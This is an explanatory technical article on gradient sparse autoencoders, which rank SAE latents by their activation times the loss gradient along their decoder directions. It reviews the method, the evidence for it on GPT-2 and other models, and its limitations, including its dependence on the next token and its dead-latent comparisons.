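# Gradient sparse autoencoders (g-SAEs): selecting latents by their downstream effect

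## Sparse autoencoders and why a small reconstruction error can still matter

A gradient sparse autoencoder (g-SAE) is a variant of the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network used to study language models. An SAE rewrites a language model's internal activity as a short list of active units, which researchers try to interpret or use to control the model. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), at Brigham Young University, introduced the g-SAE in *Features that Make a Difference*. An ordinary SAE learns only from the model's internal activity, while a g-SAE also uses an estimate of how much each unit affects the model's predictions.

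### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation, $x$. SAE researchers usually work with the residual stream, a running sum that each layer reads from and writes to. In GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in many of the experiments below, the residual stream has 768 numbers per token.

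The individual numbers in a model's activations are hard to interpret. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by storing them as overlapping directions in activation space. A feature is a direction that the model itself uses as a unit of computation, though researchers have not settled on a precise definition. An SAE produces candidate features, but nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check them against.

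The SAE has two parts. The encoder turns the activation into a much longer list of scores $z_i$, one for each hidden unit, or latent. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the latents that are active:

$$z = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad y = \text{ReLU}(z), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,y + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative scores to zero, the two $b$ vectors are learned offsets, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction $d_i$, so the reconstruction is an offset plus the sum of $y_i d_i$ over the active latents.

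Training has two competing goals. The reconstruction should be close to the original, so the training loss includes the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$. Only a few latents should be active on any one token, because a long list of active latents is no easier to read than the activation itself. Early SAEs got this sparsity from a penalty, $\lambda\|y\|_1$, the sum of the latents' activations times an adjustable weight. The penalty also reduces the activations of latents that should be active, a side effect known as shrinkage.

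Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, avoided this in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* with the TopK rule. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ latents with the largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The training loss is then essentially the reconstruction error, and the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly instead of tuning $\lambda$ to reach it. The rule scaled well enough to train an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. A g-SAE is a TopK SAE that ranks its latents differently.

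### Errors of equal size, effects of different size

The language model's own prediction loss, or cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The later layers are a fixed computation, so for a given text this loss is a function of the activation, $\mathcal{L}(x)$. The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}(x)$ is a vector that gives the rate at which the loss changes with each entry of $x$, and one backward pass through the model computes all of it.

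From the gradient one can read off the slope of the loss in any direction. For a direction $u$ of length one, that slope is the directional derivative, $\nabla\mathcal{L}(x)\cdot u$. For a small change $\delta$ to the activation,

$$\mathcal{L}(x+\delta) - \mathcal{L}(x) \approx \nabla\mathcal{L}(x)\cdot\delta$$

This is the first-order estimate, which treats the loss as linear near $x$. It also applies to single latents. Switching off latent $i$ changes the reconstruction by $-y_i d_i$, so the estimated change in loss is $-y_i\,(d_i\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L})$. Up to sign, this product of activation and slope is the latent's attribution.

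The reconstruction error does not depend on this slope. Suppose an activation has two entries and the gradient of the prediction loss is $(3, 0)$. An error of $(0.1, 0)$ raises the loss by about 0.3, while an error of $(0, 0.1)$ hardly changes it. Both have a squared error of 0.01, so SAE training penalizes them equally.

This affects which latents an SAE learns. Suppose one feature typically contributes a vector of length 2 to the activation, and another contributes a vector of length 0.1 at right angles to it. Leaving out the first adds 4 to the squared error, while leaving out the second adds 0.01. An SAE with room for only one of them will learn the first, even if the model's prediction depends almost entirely on the second. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) argued in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that a feature's effect on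 reconstruction error may be a poor guide to its importance for the network, and that an SAE may waste much of its limited capacity on unimportant features. The problem would be milder with unlimited capacity, but large models may well have far more features than any SAE has latents.

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves part of this argument by constructing two reconstructions of the same data with the same squared error and the same number of active latents. One preserves the first coordinate better and the other preserves the second better. Squared error and sparsity therefore can't determine which reconstruction is preferable, because that depends on which coordinate the later computation uses.

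The evidence on how often this happens in trained SAEs is mixed. Gao and colleagues replaced the residual stream of GPT-2 small with SAE reconstructions and measured the rise in prediction loss. When they held sparsity fixed and varied only the size of the SAE, the loss followed a clean power law in reconstruction error. Within one family of SAEs, then, better reconstruction meant better predictions, at least on average. The relationship was weaker across families, since TopK SAEs damaged the predictions less than SAEs with other activation functions at the same reconstruction error.

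*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares reconstruction error on single prompts with two measures of how badly the latents' effects accounted for the model's behavior, using six SAEs at one site in Gemma-3 1B, a small Google model. The rank correlations were between −0.11 and 0.03. Reconstruction error seems to be a reasonable guide to an SAE's overall quality but a poor guide to whether it has captured what matters on a particular prompt.

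### Bringing the output into training

Researchers proposed several remedies in 2024. The earliest of those relevant here is a short note, "Open Problem: Attribution Dictionary Learning", by Chris Olah, Adly Templeton, Trenton Bricken and Adam Jermyn, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) for April. They suggested that features have a "dual nature". Looking back toward the input, a feature is a representation of something in the text. Looking forward toward the output, it is an action, since it changes what the model does next. Both sides should be sparse, they argued, and ordinary SAE training deals only with the first. Their proposal was to add two terms to the SAE's loss:

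$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|y\|_1 + \alpha\,\|y\odot\nabla_y\mathcal{L}\|_1 + \beta\,|(x-\hat{x})\cdot\nabla_x\mathcal{L}|$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, and $\nabla_y\mathcal{L} = W_{\text{dec}}^{T}\nabla_x\mathcal{L}$ is the slope of the loss along each decoder direction. The third term is the attribution sparsity penalty. It adds up the sizes of the latents' attributions and so favors explanations in which few latents affect the output. The fourth, the unexplained-attribution penalty, is the first-order estimate of how much the reconstruction error changes the prediction loss. (The $\beta$ in this formula is a weight in the loss. Olmo and colleagues use the same letter for a different quantity.)

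The team briefly tried the new loss on a one-layer transformer and found the resulting features about as good as its usual ones. It did not consider this conclusive and asked readers to treat everything in the update as preliminary, like results a colleague might share at a lab meeting. A one-layer model is also a weak test, because it has little computation through which a small activation could have a large effect.

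Olmo and colleagues use the same framing. Their abstract refers to the "dual nature" of features as representations and as actions, though they do not cite the Anthropic note.

A month after Anthropic, Braun and colleagues used a more direct method, the end-to-end (e2e) SAE. Its reconstruction replaces the original activation and runs through the rest of the frozen model. Training minimizes the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the model's original predictions and the new ones. The loss keeps a sparsity penalty but no longer includes the reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer. The SAE could therefore learn to produce the same output through different computations in the later layers. To make this less likely, Braun and colleagues also trained a variant to match the original activations in all later layers. End-to-end SAEs need fewer active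 latents for the same prediction quality, but they train more slowly.

The g-SAE keeps plain reconstruction error as its loss and uses the gradient only to choose which $k$ latents stay active. This helps only if the gradient contains usable information about which directions matter, which Olmo and colleagues tested in two experiments on GPT-2.

### Is the loss steeper along feature directions?

The first experiment compares how steeply the loss changes along feature directions and along random ones. The true feature directions are unknown, so the team used differences between pairs of real activations, $x_i - x_j$, as a stand-in. If activations are sums of features, these differences are also combinations of features. The team computed the average absolute directional derivative of the loss along these differences and along two kinds of random direction. Isotropic directions are equally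 likely to point anywhere in the space, while covariance-matched directions have a spread similar to that of real activations. From layer 3 onward, the loss was clearly steeper along the real differences than along either kind of random direction. The team concluded that a model's output is particularly sensitive, locally, to changes in feature directions.

Other work on GPT-2 gives reasons for caution. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) reported that moving one activation toward another real one changes the output sooner than moving it in a random direction. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) then identified a flaw in that comparison. Moving toward another activation partly subtracts the starting activation, which has a large effect of its own. When Lee and Heimersheim instead used differences between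 two unrelated activations, the effect on the output was almost the same as for covariance-matched random directions. Heimersheim later added a note to the earlier post saying he was less confident in its result.

Olmo and colleagues took differences between arbitrary activations, so the flaw should not apply to their result, but it is still in tension with the corrected one. The difference in what was measured may explain this. Lee and Heimersheim moved activations by a finite distance and measured KL divergence, whose slope at the starting point is zero in every direction. Olmo and colleagues measured the slope of the prediction loss at the starting point itself. Real differences could have steeper slopes without having larger effects at a distance, which would be a problem for a method that relies on slopes.

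Another gap is that the difference between two activations combines a couple of hundred features, by Heimersheim and Mendel's estimate, while a g-SAE ranks latents one at a time. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested single directions in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They rotated an activation toward a candidate feature direction until later layers responded strongly, then repeated this for mixtures of two candidates. They used the angles to fit an exponent $p$, which equals 2 if mixtures trigger the response as easily as pure directions do and exceeds 2 if mixtures need a larger rotation.

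In Gemma-2-9B, the mean exponent was 2.28 for the decoder directions of frequently active SAE latents, 2.42 for directions built from contrasting prompts (such as "He ran home" and "She ran home"), and 2.03 for random directions. The result for contrasting prompts held in five other models. This supports the idea that models respond specially to individual feature directions, including those an SAE finds. However, the evidence concerns pushes large enough to cause a response, so we can infer little from it about the initial slope.

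### Does the gradient predict the effect of a perturbation?

In the second experiment, Olmo and colleagues added random isotropic vectors of various lengths to GPT-2's activations and recorded the change in prediction loss. They then tested how well the length of the added vector and the first-order estimate from the gradient each predicted that change. Length was a weak predictor. The gradient estimate generally did better, especially for small perturbations and in late layers. The effect of a perturbation could vary by up to three orders of magnitude depending on its direction.

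The description of this experiment is inconsistent. According to the text, the perturbations are applied to the outputs of MLP blocks (the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time), but according to the figure caption, the data come from the residual stream after the layer. This probably matters little, because in GPT-2 the MLP output is the last thing a layer adds to the residual stream, so adding a vector to either has the same downstream effect. The only difference is the typical size of the activation, which affects what counts as a small perturbation.

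The choice of perturbation is a more serious limitation, because SAE errors are not random isotropic vectors. Lee and Heimersheim confirmed an earlier finding that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changes GPT-2's predictions much more than an isotropic perturbation of the same length does. Covariance-matched perturbations came much closer to the effect of real SAE errors, though this varied by layer. This is further evidence that length alone is a poor measure of harm. It also means the correlations Olmo and colleagues measured may not hold for real SAE errors.

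Pooling many different tokens, as this experiment did, creates a further difficulty. The loss is steep in most directions on some tokens and flat on others, so a gradient estimate will predict effects well across the pool even if it only identifies the sensitive tokens. To rank latents on a single token, it has to identify the sensitive directions.

### Activation plateaus and the reach of the estimate

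Olmo and colleagues list activation plateaus among the limitations of their work. These are regions around real activations where small changes have almost no effect on the output. In one of Heimersheim and Mendel's tests on GPT-2, the output barely changed until they had rotated the activation by about 40 degrees. If the loss is flat near an activation, its gradient there may be no guide to the effect of a larger change. Olmo and colleagues also cite *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024), which found that artificial activations assembled from SAE latents lack the plateaus that surround real ones. They suggest that a term for higher-order derivatives might help, but they do not know how to compute one efficiently.

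The problem is likely to be worse in early layers. In *Activation plateaus where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found that plateaus in GPT-2 Large became flatter as more layers separated the change from the measurement. Freezing the outputs of the MLP blocks made the plateaus disappear. This fits with the gradient estimate working best in late layers, where few MLP blocks remain to flatten the response.

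Guo, Li and Chen made a more direct check in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (October 2026). They switched off single latents in four models and compared the measured change in the log-probability of the correct answer with the gradient's prediction. All four SAEs were ordinary ones trained on the residual stream.

| Model | Prediction had the right sign | Correlation with measured effect |
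|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 0.97 |

So the gradient can still be useful for changes as large as removing a latent, despite plateaus. One example, which the authors selected after the main analysis, also shows that a larger change to the activations can have a smaller effect on the output. Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing one latent changed the activations by a vector of length 97 and raised the probability to 0.353. Removing another changed them by a vector of length 24 and raised it to 0.403. The gradient came close to predicting both effects.

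The g-SAE ranks latents only by the size of their estimated effect, so the correlations are more relevant to it than the signs. The correlations are moderate on the two Gemma models.

The estimate is also accurate only over a limited range. Guo and colleagues pushed activations along decoder directions by up to five times each latent's maximum activation. When the push equaled the maximum, the estimate was off by more than half its size for 4 to 24 percent of the latents chosen by a standard discovery method. At five times the maximum, it was off by that much for 65 to 74 percent of them.

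Predictions can also be wrong when several latents are removed at once. On a prompt about Italy's most widely spoken language, the summed predictions for two sets of ten latents were positive, but removing either set lowered the probability of the right answer. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, a first-order approximation ranked the joint effects of groups of features with a fidelity of 0.59 on one steering task, and adding terms for pairs of features raised this to 0.78. A TopK SAE typically keeps dozens of latents per token, and a ranking that scores each latent separately leaves out the interactions between them.

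## How a g-SAE chooses which latents to keep

A g-SAE has the same encoder and decoder as a TopK SAE. Olmo and colleagues changed only the rule that picks the set $K$ of latents to keep:

$$K = \text{TopK}\left(z + \beta\, z \odot \left|W_{\text{dec}}^{T}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(x)\right|\right)$$

Entry $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}^{T}\nabla\mathcal{L}(x)$ is $d_i\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(x)$, the slope of the prediction loss along latent $i$'s decoder direction. The rule therefore gives each latent a ranking score

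$$s_i = z_i\left(1 + \beta\,|d_i\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(x)|\right)$$

and keeps the $k$ latents with the highest scores. The researcher sets $\beta$ before training, and it controls how much the slope counts.

The ranking score only determines which latents stay. Those latents keep their original values $z_i$ in the reconstruction and the rest become zero, so a steep slope never makes a latent more active. If $\beta = 0$, the slopes have no effect and the g-SAE is an ordinary TopK SAE. If $\beta$ is very large, the 1 in the formula has little effect and the ranking depends on $z_i\,|d_i\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}|$, the size of the latent's attribution. The factor in parentheses is always positive, so a latent with a negative $z_i$ can never rank above one with a positive $z_i$.

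### Where the gradient term comes from

Apart from the factor $\beta$, the second term of the ranking score is the first-order estimate introduced above of how much switching off latent $i$ changes the loss, without its sign:

$$\left|\mathcal{L}(x - z_i d_i) - \mathcal{L}(x)\right| \approx z_i\,|d_i\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(x)| \qquad (z_i > 0)$$

Measuring each latent's effect exactly would take a separate run of the later layers, and many of the g-SAEs in the paper have 15,360 latents. Estimating all the effects together takes one backward pass and one matrix multiplication.

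Researchers had already used this product to study trained SAEs. In its *Circuits Updates* for March 2024, Anthropic took the text "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and measured how steeply the difference between the model's scores for "basketball" and "golf" changed along each latent's decoder direction. It then multiplied that slope by the latent's activation. The top latent responded to basketball vocabulary such as "layup" and "point guard". Olmo and colleagues compare their term to attribution patching, which estimates what would happen if part of an activation took the value it has on a second prompt. In a g-SAE, the replacement value is zero.

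The absolute value discards the sign of the effect, so a latent whose removal would improve the prediction ranks as high as one whose removal would worsen it by the same amount. This is reasonable for a tool meant to describe what the model does, including its mistakes.

The estimate also assumes that the other latents stay as they are, whereas under a TopK rule, when one latent drops out, another takes its place. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured the effect of a similar assumption in ordinary TopK SAEs by switching off one latent at a time and checking which latents an SAE one layer later selected. On five pairs of public SAEs for small Pythia models, the later selection changed in 74 to 89 percent of cases. When it did, the latents that entered or left accounted for most of the change in the later SAE's output. On one pair, the usual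 first-order prediction, which keeps the original selection, had a median error of 0.739 relative to the true change. Applying the TopK rule again to the predicted scores reduced this to 0.121.

g-SAEs, which Li did not study, have the same kind of hard cutoff. Two latents that trade places at the cutoff have almost equal values in a TopK SAE, but their values can be very different in a g-SAE because the cutoff applies to the ranking score rather than to the values themselves.

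### A worked example

Suppose an SAE has four latents, $k = 2$ and $\beta = 10^5$. The numbers are invented, but the slopes are about as large as those Olmo and colleagues report.

| Latent | $z_i$ | Slope size (× 10⁻⁵) | Ranking score $s_i$ | Attribution size (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 5 × 1.2 = 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 4 × 2.5 = 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4 | 1.5 × 5 = 7.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 | 0.5 |

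A TopK SAE keeps latents 1 and 2, which have the largest $z_i$. The g-SAE keeps latents 2 and 3. Latent 3 is less than a third as active as latent 1, but the loss is twenty times as steep along its direction.

If the four decoder directions are orthogonal unit vectors and all four latents together would reproduce the activation exactly, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped values. This is $1.5^2 + 1^2 = 3.25$ for the TopK SAE and $5^2 + 1^2 = 26$ for the g-SAE. However, the g-SAE drops less attribution, a total of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ compared with 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ for the TopK SAE. These totals are upper limits on the first-order change in loss, since effects with opposite signs partly cancel.

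So the g-SAE's selection has eight times the squared error but less than a quarter of the estimated harm. Whether it is the better selection depends on how accurate the estimate is. The estimate is also less reliable for this selection, because the error vector is 5.1 units long instead of 1.8 and a first-order estimate generally gets worse with distance.

This may be part of the reason a very large $\beta$ does not work. Olmo and colleagues found that both reconstruction error and added loss (the relative rise in prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the real activation) get worse when $\beta$ is too large, and concluded that both terms are needed. A ranking by attribution alone can drop a latent of any size if the loss happens to be flat along its direction at that point. The first term prevents this when $z_i$ is large enough. In the example, latent 1 would still be selected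 for any $\beta$ below 70,000.

### One training step

The language model stays frozen throughout. A training step on a batch of text goes as follows:

1. The language model processes the text. The training program stores the activation $x$ at the chosen layer and computes the prediction loss.
2. A backward pass computes the gradient of that loss with respect to $x$ and stops there.
3. The encoder computes $z$. Multiplying the gradient by $W_{\text{dec}}^{T}$ gives the slope along every decoder direction.
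4. The program ranks the latents by $s_i$ and sets all but the top $k$ to zero.
5. The decoder builds the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ from the latents that remain, and the program computes the reconstruction error.
6. The program adjusts the SAE's weights to reduce that error. Apart from the shared offset $b_{\text{dec}}$, only the weights of the selected latents change.

The gradient of the prediction loss affects only the ranking in step 4. Step 6 treats the selection as fixed and still minimizes plain reconstruction error.

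The selection nevertheless shapes the dictionary, because a latent learns only on tokens where it is active. According to Olmo and colleagues, with a high $\beta$ the decoder has to learn to rebuild the activation from latents with large estimated effects. The encoder gets updates only for those same latents, so it has to learn to break the activation down along influential directions. Over many steps, a latent whose direction has little effect on the loss is selected less often and gets less training.

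The selection determines which latents get an update, but the reconstruction error still determines the direction of each update. For squared error, a training step moves the decoder direction of a selected latent by an amount proportional to $z_i\,(x - \hat{x})$, toward whatever the reconstruction missed. In the example, the g-SAE missed $5d_1 + d_4$, so the directions of latents 2 and 3 both move mostly toward $d_1$. This has little effect on a single token, but if latents 1 and 2 are regularly present together and latent 1 is regularly left out, $d_2$ will gradually take on some of $d_1$, and latent 2 will represent a mixture. TopK SAEs have the same problem, but the effect is weaker because they leave out the smallest latents.

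The shift toward influential directions seems modest. Olmo and colleagues measured the average slope of the loss along samples of 30 decoder directions at layer 7 of GPT-2 small, grouping them by how similar each was to its nearest neighbor in the same SAE. In the middle group, the average was 2.54 × 10⁻⁵ for the g-SAE and 2.31 × 10⁻⁵ for the TopK SAE, a difference of about 10 percent.

### What a beta of 100,000 means

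Olmo and colleagues used $\beta = 10^5$. Whether this is large depends on the scale of the gradient, which depends on how the training program adds up the loss.

A program normally computes one loss for many tokens at once. PyTorch's cross-entropy function averages the loss over these tokens by default, but it can also sum it. With 1,000 tokens, averaging makes the loss and its gradient at every activation a thousandth of what summing would give. A g-SAE with $\beta = 10^5$ and an averaged loss would then make the same selections as one with $\beta = 100$ and a summed loss. Someone who copies the value of $\beta$ but changes the batch size may therefore select different latents.

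Olmo and colleagues report slopes between 2.07 and 2.86 × 10⁻⁵ for g-SAE directions. Multiplied by $10^5$, these slopes would make the gradient term two to three times as large as the activation term and so strongly affect the ranking. This holds only if the reported slopes have the same scale as those in training, which Olmo and colleagues do not specify. The reported slopes come from sequences of 300 tokens, and their small size suggests an average over many tokens. With a slope of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, even a push of 50 units, a strength used in the steering experiments, would change the loss by only about 0.001 to first order. If training averaged over a batch of 32 such sequences instead of one, the slopes would be 32 times smaller, and the gradient term would be less than a tenth of the activation term.

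Even with a fixed $\beta$, the balance between activation size and attribution also varies from token to token, and averages across tokens don't show this variation. The ranking is close to that of a TopK SAE where the loss is nearly flat in every direction, while attribution mostly determines the ranking where the loss is steep.

### The encoder needs the next token

Computing the prediction loss or its gradient requires knowing which token came next. The g-SAE encoder therefore uses information that a TopK encoder lacks and that the language model did not have when it produced the activation.

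Suppose two documents begin with "The capital of France is", and one continues with "Paris" and the other with "a". GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activations at "is" are identical in both. A TopK SAE therefore selects the same latents for both, but a g-SAE may select different ones because the two continuations give different gradients. If the training program computes the loss over a whole passage, the gradient also includes the activation's effect on later predictions, so the selection can depend on words much later in the passage.

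Because a g-SAE uses the next token to choose its latents, they are harder to interpret. Researchers usually interpret a latent by looking at the texts on which it is active. With a g-SAE, a latent could be active before "Paris" partly because the next word is "Paris", even if the model had expected something else. Using the next token also gives the g-SAE an advantage in comparisons of added loss, because the loss is measured on that same token. The absolute value limits this advantage by preventing the rule from favoring latents that make the correct token more likely over those that make it less likely. But the rule can still favor latents that matter for that token's probability.

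During live generation there is no next token yet, so a g-SAE cannot encode the current activation the way it did in training. Olmo and colleagues mention that running a g-SAE requires backpropagation, but they treat this as a question of computing power, and more of that would not supply the missing token.

There are ways around this, each with a drawback. One could wait for the model to choose a token and then encode the previous position, one step late. One could replace the prediction loss with a quantity that does not depend on the next token, such as the difference between two words' scores in Anthropic's basketball example, but then someone has to choose the words. Averaging the gradient over all possible next tokens, weighted by the model's own probabilities $p_t$, does not work at all, because the result is always zero:

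$$\sum_t p_t\,\nabla(-\log p_t) = -\sum_t \nabla p_t = -\nabla\sum_t p_t = 0$$

The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to one. Averaging the absolute slopes would avoid the cancellation, but it would take a separate backward pass for each candidate token.

The simplest option is to drop the gradient term after training and rank by $z_i$ alone. In the worked example, this would bring back latent 1 and remove latent 3. The decoder would then receive combinations of latents that rarely or never occurred in training.

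None of this affects the decoder directions $d_i$, which are fixed once training ends. To steer a model, a researcher adds a multiple of $d_i$ to the activation, which requires no encoding.

### Other places to use the gradient

A g-SAE uses the gradient in its selection rule, which is one of several places a gradient can be used. Anthropic's attribution penalties, described above, put it in the SAE's training loss. Olmo and colleagues found that doing so "tends to be unstable and expensive", and they count avoiding it as a major advantage of their method.

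The remark about heavy computation probably does not apply to every such penalty. Anthropic's version uses the gradient at the original activation. That gradient does not depend on the SAE's weights, so the training program can compute it once and treat it as a constant, as a g-SAE does. A penalty based on the gradient at the reconstruction would take more computation, because training would need second derivatives of the language model.

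Derivative penalties can also take fairly little extra compute in other settings. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the input and output of an MLP block, with a penalty on the Jacobian, the table of slopes that relates each input latent to each output latent. The full Jacobian would have had about a trillion entries per batch, but only the entries for active latents matter, and the team derived an efficient formula for those by hand. Training a pair on Pythia-70M took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one standard SAE, so it took only about 9 percent longer than training two standard SAEs. Because this penalty covers a single MLP block, the result gives little evidence about the stability of a penalty that depends on the whole rest of the model.

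Another drawback of penalizing attributions is that training can lower the penalty by shrinking the activations of the most influential latents, much as the older sparsity penalty shrinks all active latents. A g-SAE avoids this shrinkage because every selected latent keeps its value.

Researchers can also train an SAE as usual and apply the gradient afterwards. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) ranks latents this way, using a method confusingly named GradSAE. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) uses the same projection to choose training examples for language models. For each example, it samples eight responses and projects the gradient at every response token onto the decoder directions. It then averages the 128 largest entries from each token into a profile of the example.

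In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) used the gradient between training runs to look for latents that stay useful across runs, since SAEs often learn different latents each time. A Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries of increasing size. Each has to reconstruct the activation on its own, which encourages the latents in the smallest dictionary to represent general features.

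They worked with layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, and SAEs with about 65,000 latents. After each run, they computed the absolute value of activation times slope for every latent in the smallest dictionary, and scored each latent by the 99th percentile of this value over many tokens. The core for the next run was the smallest set of latents whose scores made up 90 percent of the total. They carried over only the core's encoder vectors, which stayed frozen, and restarted everything else from random values. After seven cycles, 197 latents were in both of the last two cores.

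Martin-Linares and Ling then trained new SAEs around these 197 encoder vectors and compared them with ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests. The new SAEs matched or outperformed the ordinary ones on several measures. The clearest gains were on absorption, where a general latent fails to activate because a more specific one activates instead, and on RAVEL, which tests whether one can change a single attribute of an entity without changing others. Automated interpretability measures how well a language model's description of a latent predicts when it activates. This score dropped sharply when few latents were active.

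In these SAEs the core latents were exempt from the sparsity limit, which could have given them an unfair advantage, but a second set of SAEs with the limit applied to all latents showed similar overall trends. The gradient's contribution is less clear. When Martin-Linares and Ling repeated the training with a core of random vectors, the SAE almost stopped using that core, whereas it kept using the distilled one. They concluded that attribution-guided distillation was essential, but almost any vectors from a trained SAE would probably do better than random ones. A fairer test would compare the distilled core with one of the same size chosen by activation alone.

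The gradient has a smaller role here than in a g-SAE. It helps to choose 197 encoder vectors, based on many tokens at once, but is not used to encode any particular token. The finished SAE needs only the activation, so it works during live generation. Finding the core requires repeated training, but each later SAE built around that core takes no more compute to train than an ordinary Matryoshka SAE.

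## Reconstruction quality, unused latents and the cost of gradients

Olmo and colleagues ran their main tests on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. They trained g-SAEs with $\beta = 10^5$ on about 14 million tokens and compared them with TopK and end-to-end SAEs. In one comparison they kept 32 latents active and varied the dictionary size. In the others they fixed the dictionary at 15,360 latents, 20 times the width of the residual stream, and varied the number of active latents, $L_0$.

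They measured the effect on the model's predictions with added loss, and the reconstruction error with NMSE:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{added}}(x) = \frac{\mathcal{L}(\hat{x}) - \mathcal{L}(x)}{\mathcal{L}(x)}, \qquad \text{NMSE}(x) = \frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|_2}{\|x\|_2}$$

If the model's prediction loss is 3.0 and the reconstruction raises it to 3.3, the added loss is 0.3/3.0 = 0.1. NMSE stands for normalized mean squared error, although this formula does not square the lengths. A value of 0.5 here would be 0.25 in a paper that squares them.

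### Reconstruction error and added loss

With the same number of active latents, the g-SAE had about the same NMSE as the TopK SAE and a slightly lower added loss. This gap in added loss was larger when more latents were active. The g-SAE's added loss also fell faster as the dictionary grew, which Olmo and colleagues took as a sign that g-SAEs make better use of additional latents.

Applying the gradient ranking to an unchanged dictionary would normally raise the reconstruction error, as in the worked example above, because the ranking sometimes drops large latents. Given the NMSE result, either the g-SAE's encoder and decoder adapted to this ranking during training, or the gradient changed fairly few of the selections.

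The March 2025 revision added a test across GPT-2 sizes. This is a useful check on scale, though the largest GPT-2 model has only 1.5 billion parameters. Because the GPT-2 models share an architecture and training data, the test gives little evidence about other model families.

### Unused latents

A latent that never activates takes up space in the dictionary without contributing anything. Olmo and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it was silent for five consecutive batches. The table gives the percentage of dead latents in each type of SAE:

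| Active latents ($L_0$) | TopK | g-SAE | e2e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 92% | 88% | 87% |
| 10 | 81% | 71% | 68% |
| 32 | 43% | 34% | 29% |
| 64 | 26% | 19% | 16% |

The g-SAE had fewer dead latents than the TopK SAE at every sparsity level. It tied with the end-to-end SAE at $L_0 = 3$ and had more dead latents than it at every other level. The paper's claim that g-SAEs have fewer dead latents than other architectures is therefore true only of the comparison with TopK.

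The first version of the paper offered a possible explanation, which the revision dropped. Gradients fluctuate from token to token, so the ranking is somewhat random and occasionally selects an unused latent, which lets that latent learn. This is plausible, but testing it would require a control, such as a TopK SAE with random noise of a similar size added to its ranking.

The five-batch definition of a dead latent is also strict. If a batch held 4,096 tokens, five batches would be about 20,000 tokens, and a latent that activates on one token in 50,000 would be silent through all five about two-thirds of the time. Some of the "dead" latents may just be rare. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) follows OpenAI's recipe for TopK SAEs, which adds a loss term to revive a latent once it has been silent for 10 million tokens. That wait would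 last for most of a 14-million-token training run. Such a term could have reduced the g-SAE's advantage, but Olmo and colleagues do not say whether their TopK baseline had one.

The difference in dead latents also complicates the added-loss comparison. With 15,360 latents and $L_0 = 32$, the percentages in the table would leave about 10,100 live latents in the g-SAE and 8,800 in the TopK SAE. The g-SAE would then have about 16 percent more live latents, and larger dictionaries generally give lower added loss.

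### Better latents or better selection?

The lower added loss could also come from how the g-SAE selects latents. The g-SAE uses the gradient to encode activations, even during evaluation, and dropping latents with little first-order effect on the loss should lower added loss even if the dictionary is no better. The g-SAE's use of the next token, discussed above, adds to this advantage.

The patterns in the results fit this explanation too. A larger dictionary gives the rule more candidates on each token, so added loss could fall faster as the dictionary grows. When more latents are active, the reconstruction error is smaller and the first-order estimate is likely to be more accurate, so selection could help more. Better latents might produce the same patterns, so the results do not distinguish between the two explanations.

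A simple test would be to encode activations with the trained g-SAE dictionary under the plain TopK rule. If the g-SAE kept its advantage, the latents themselves would be better. The reverse test would be to apply the gradient ranking to an ordinary TopK dictionary. If that SAE improved as much as the g-SAE had, selection would be enough to explain the gain. Olmo and colleagues report neither test.

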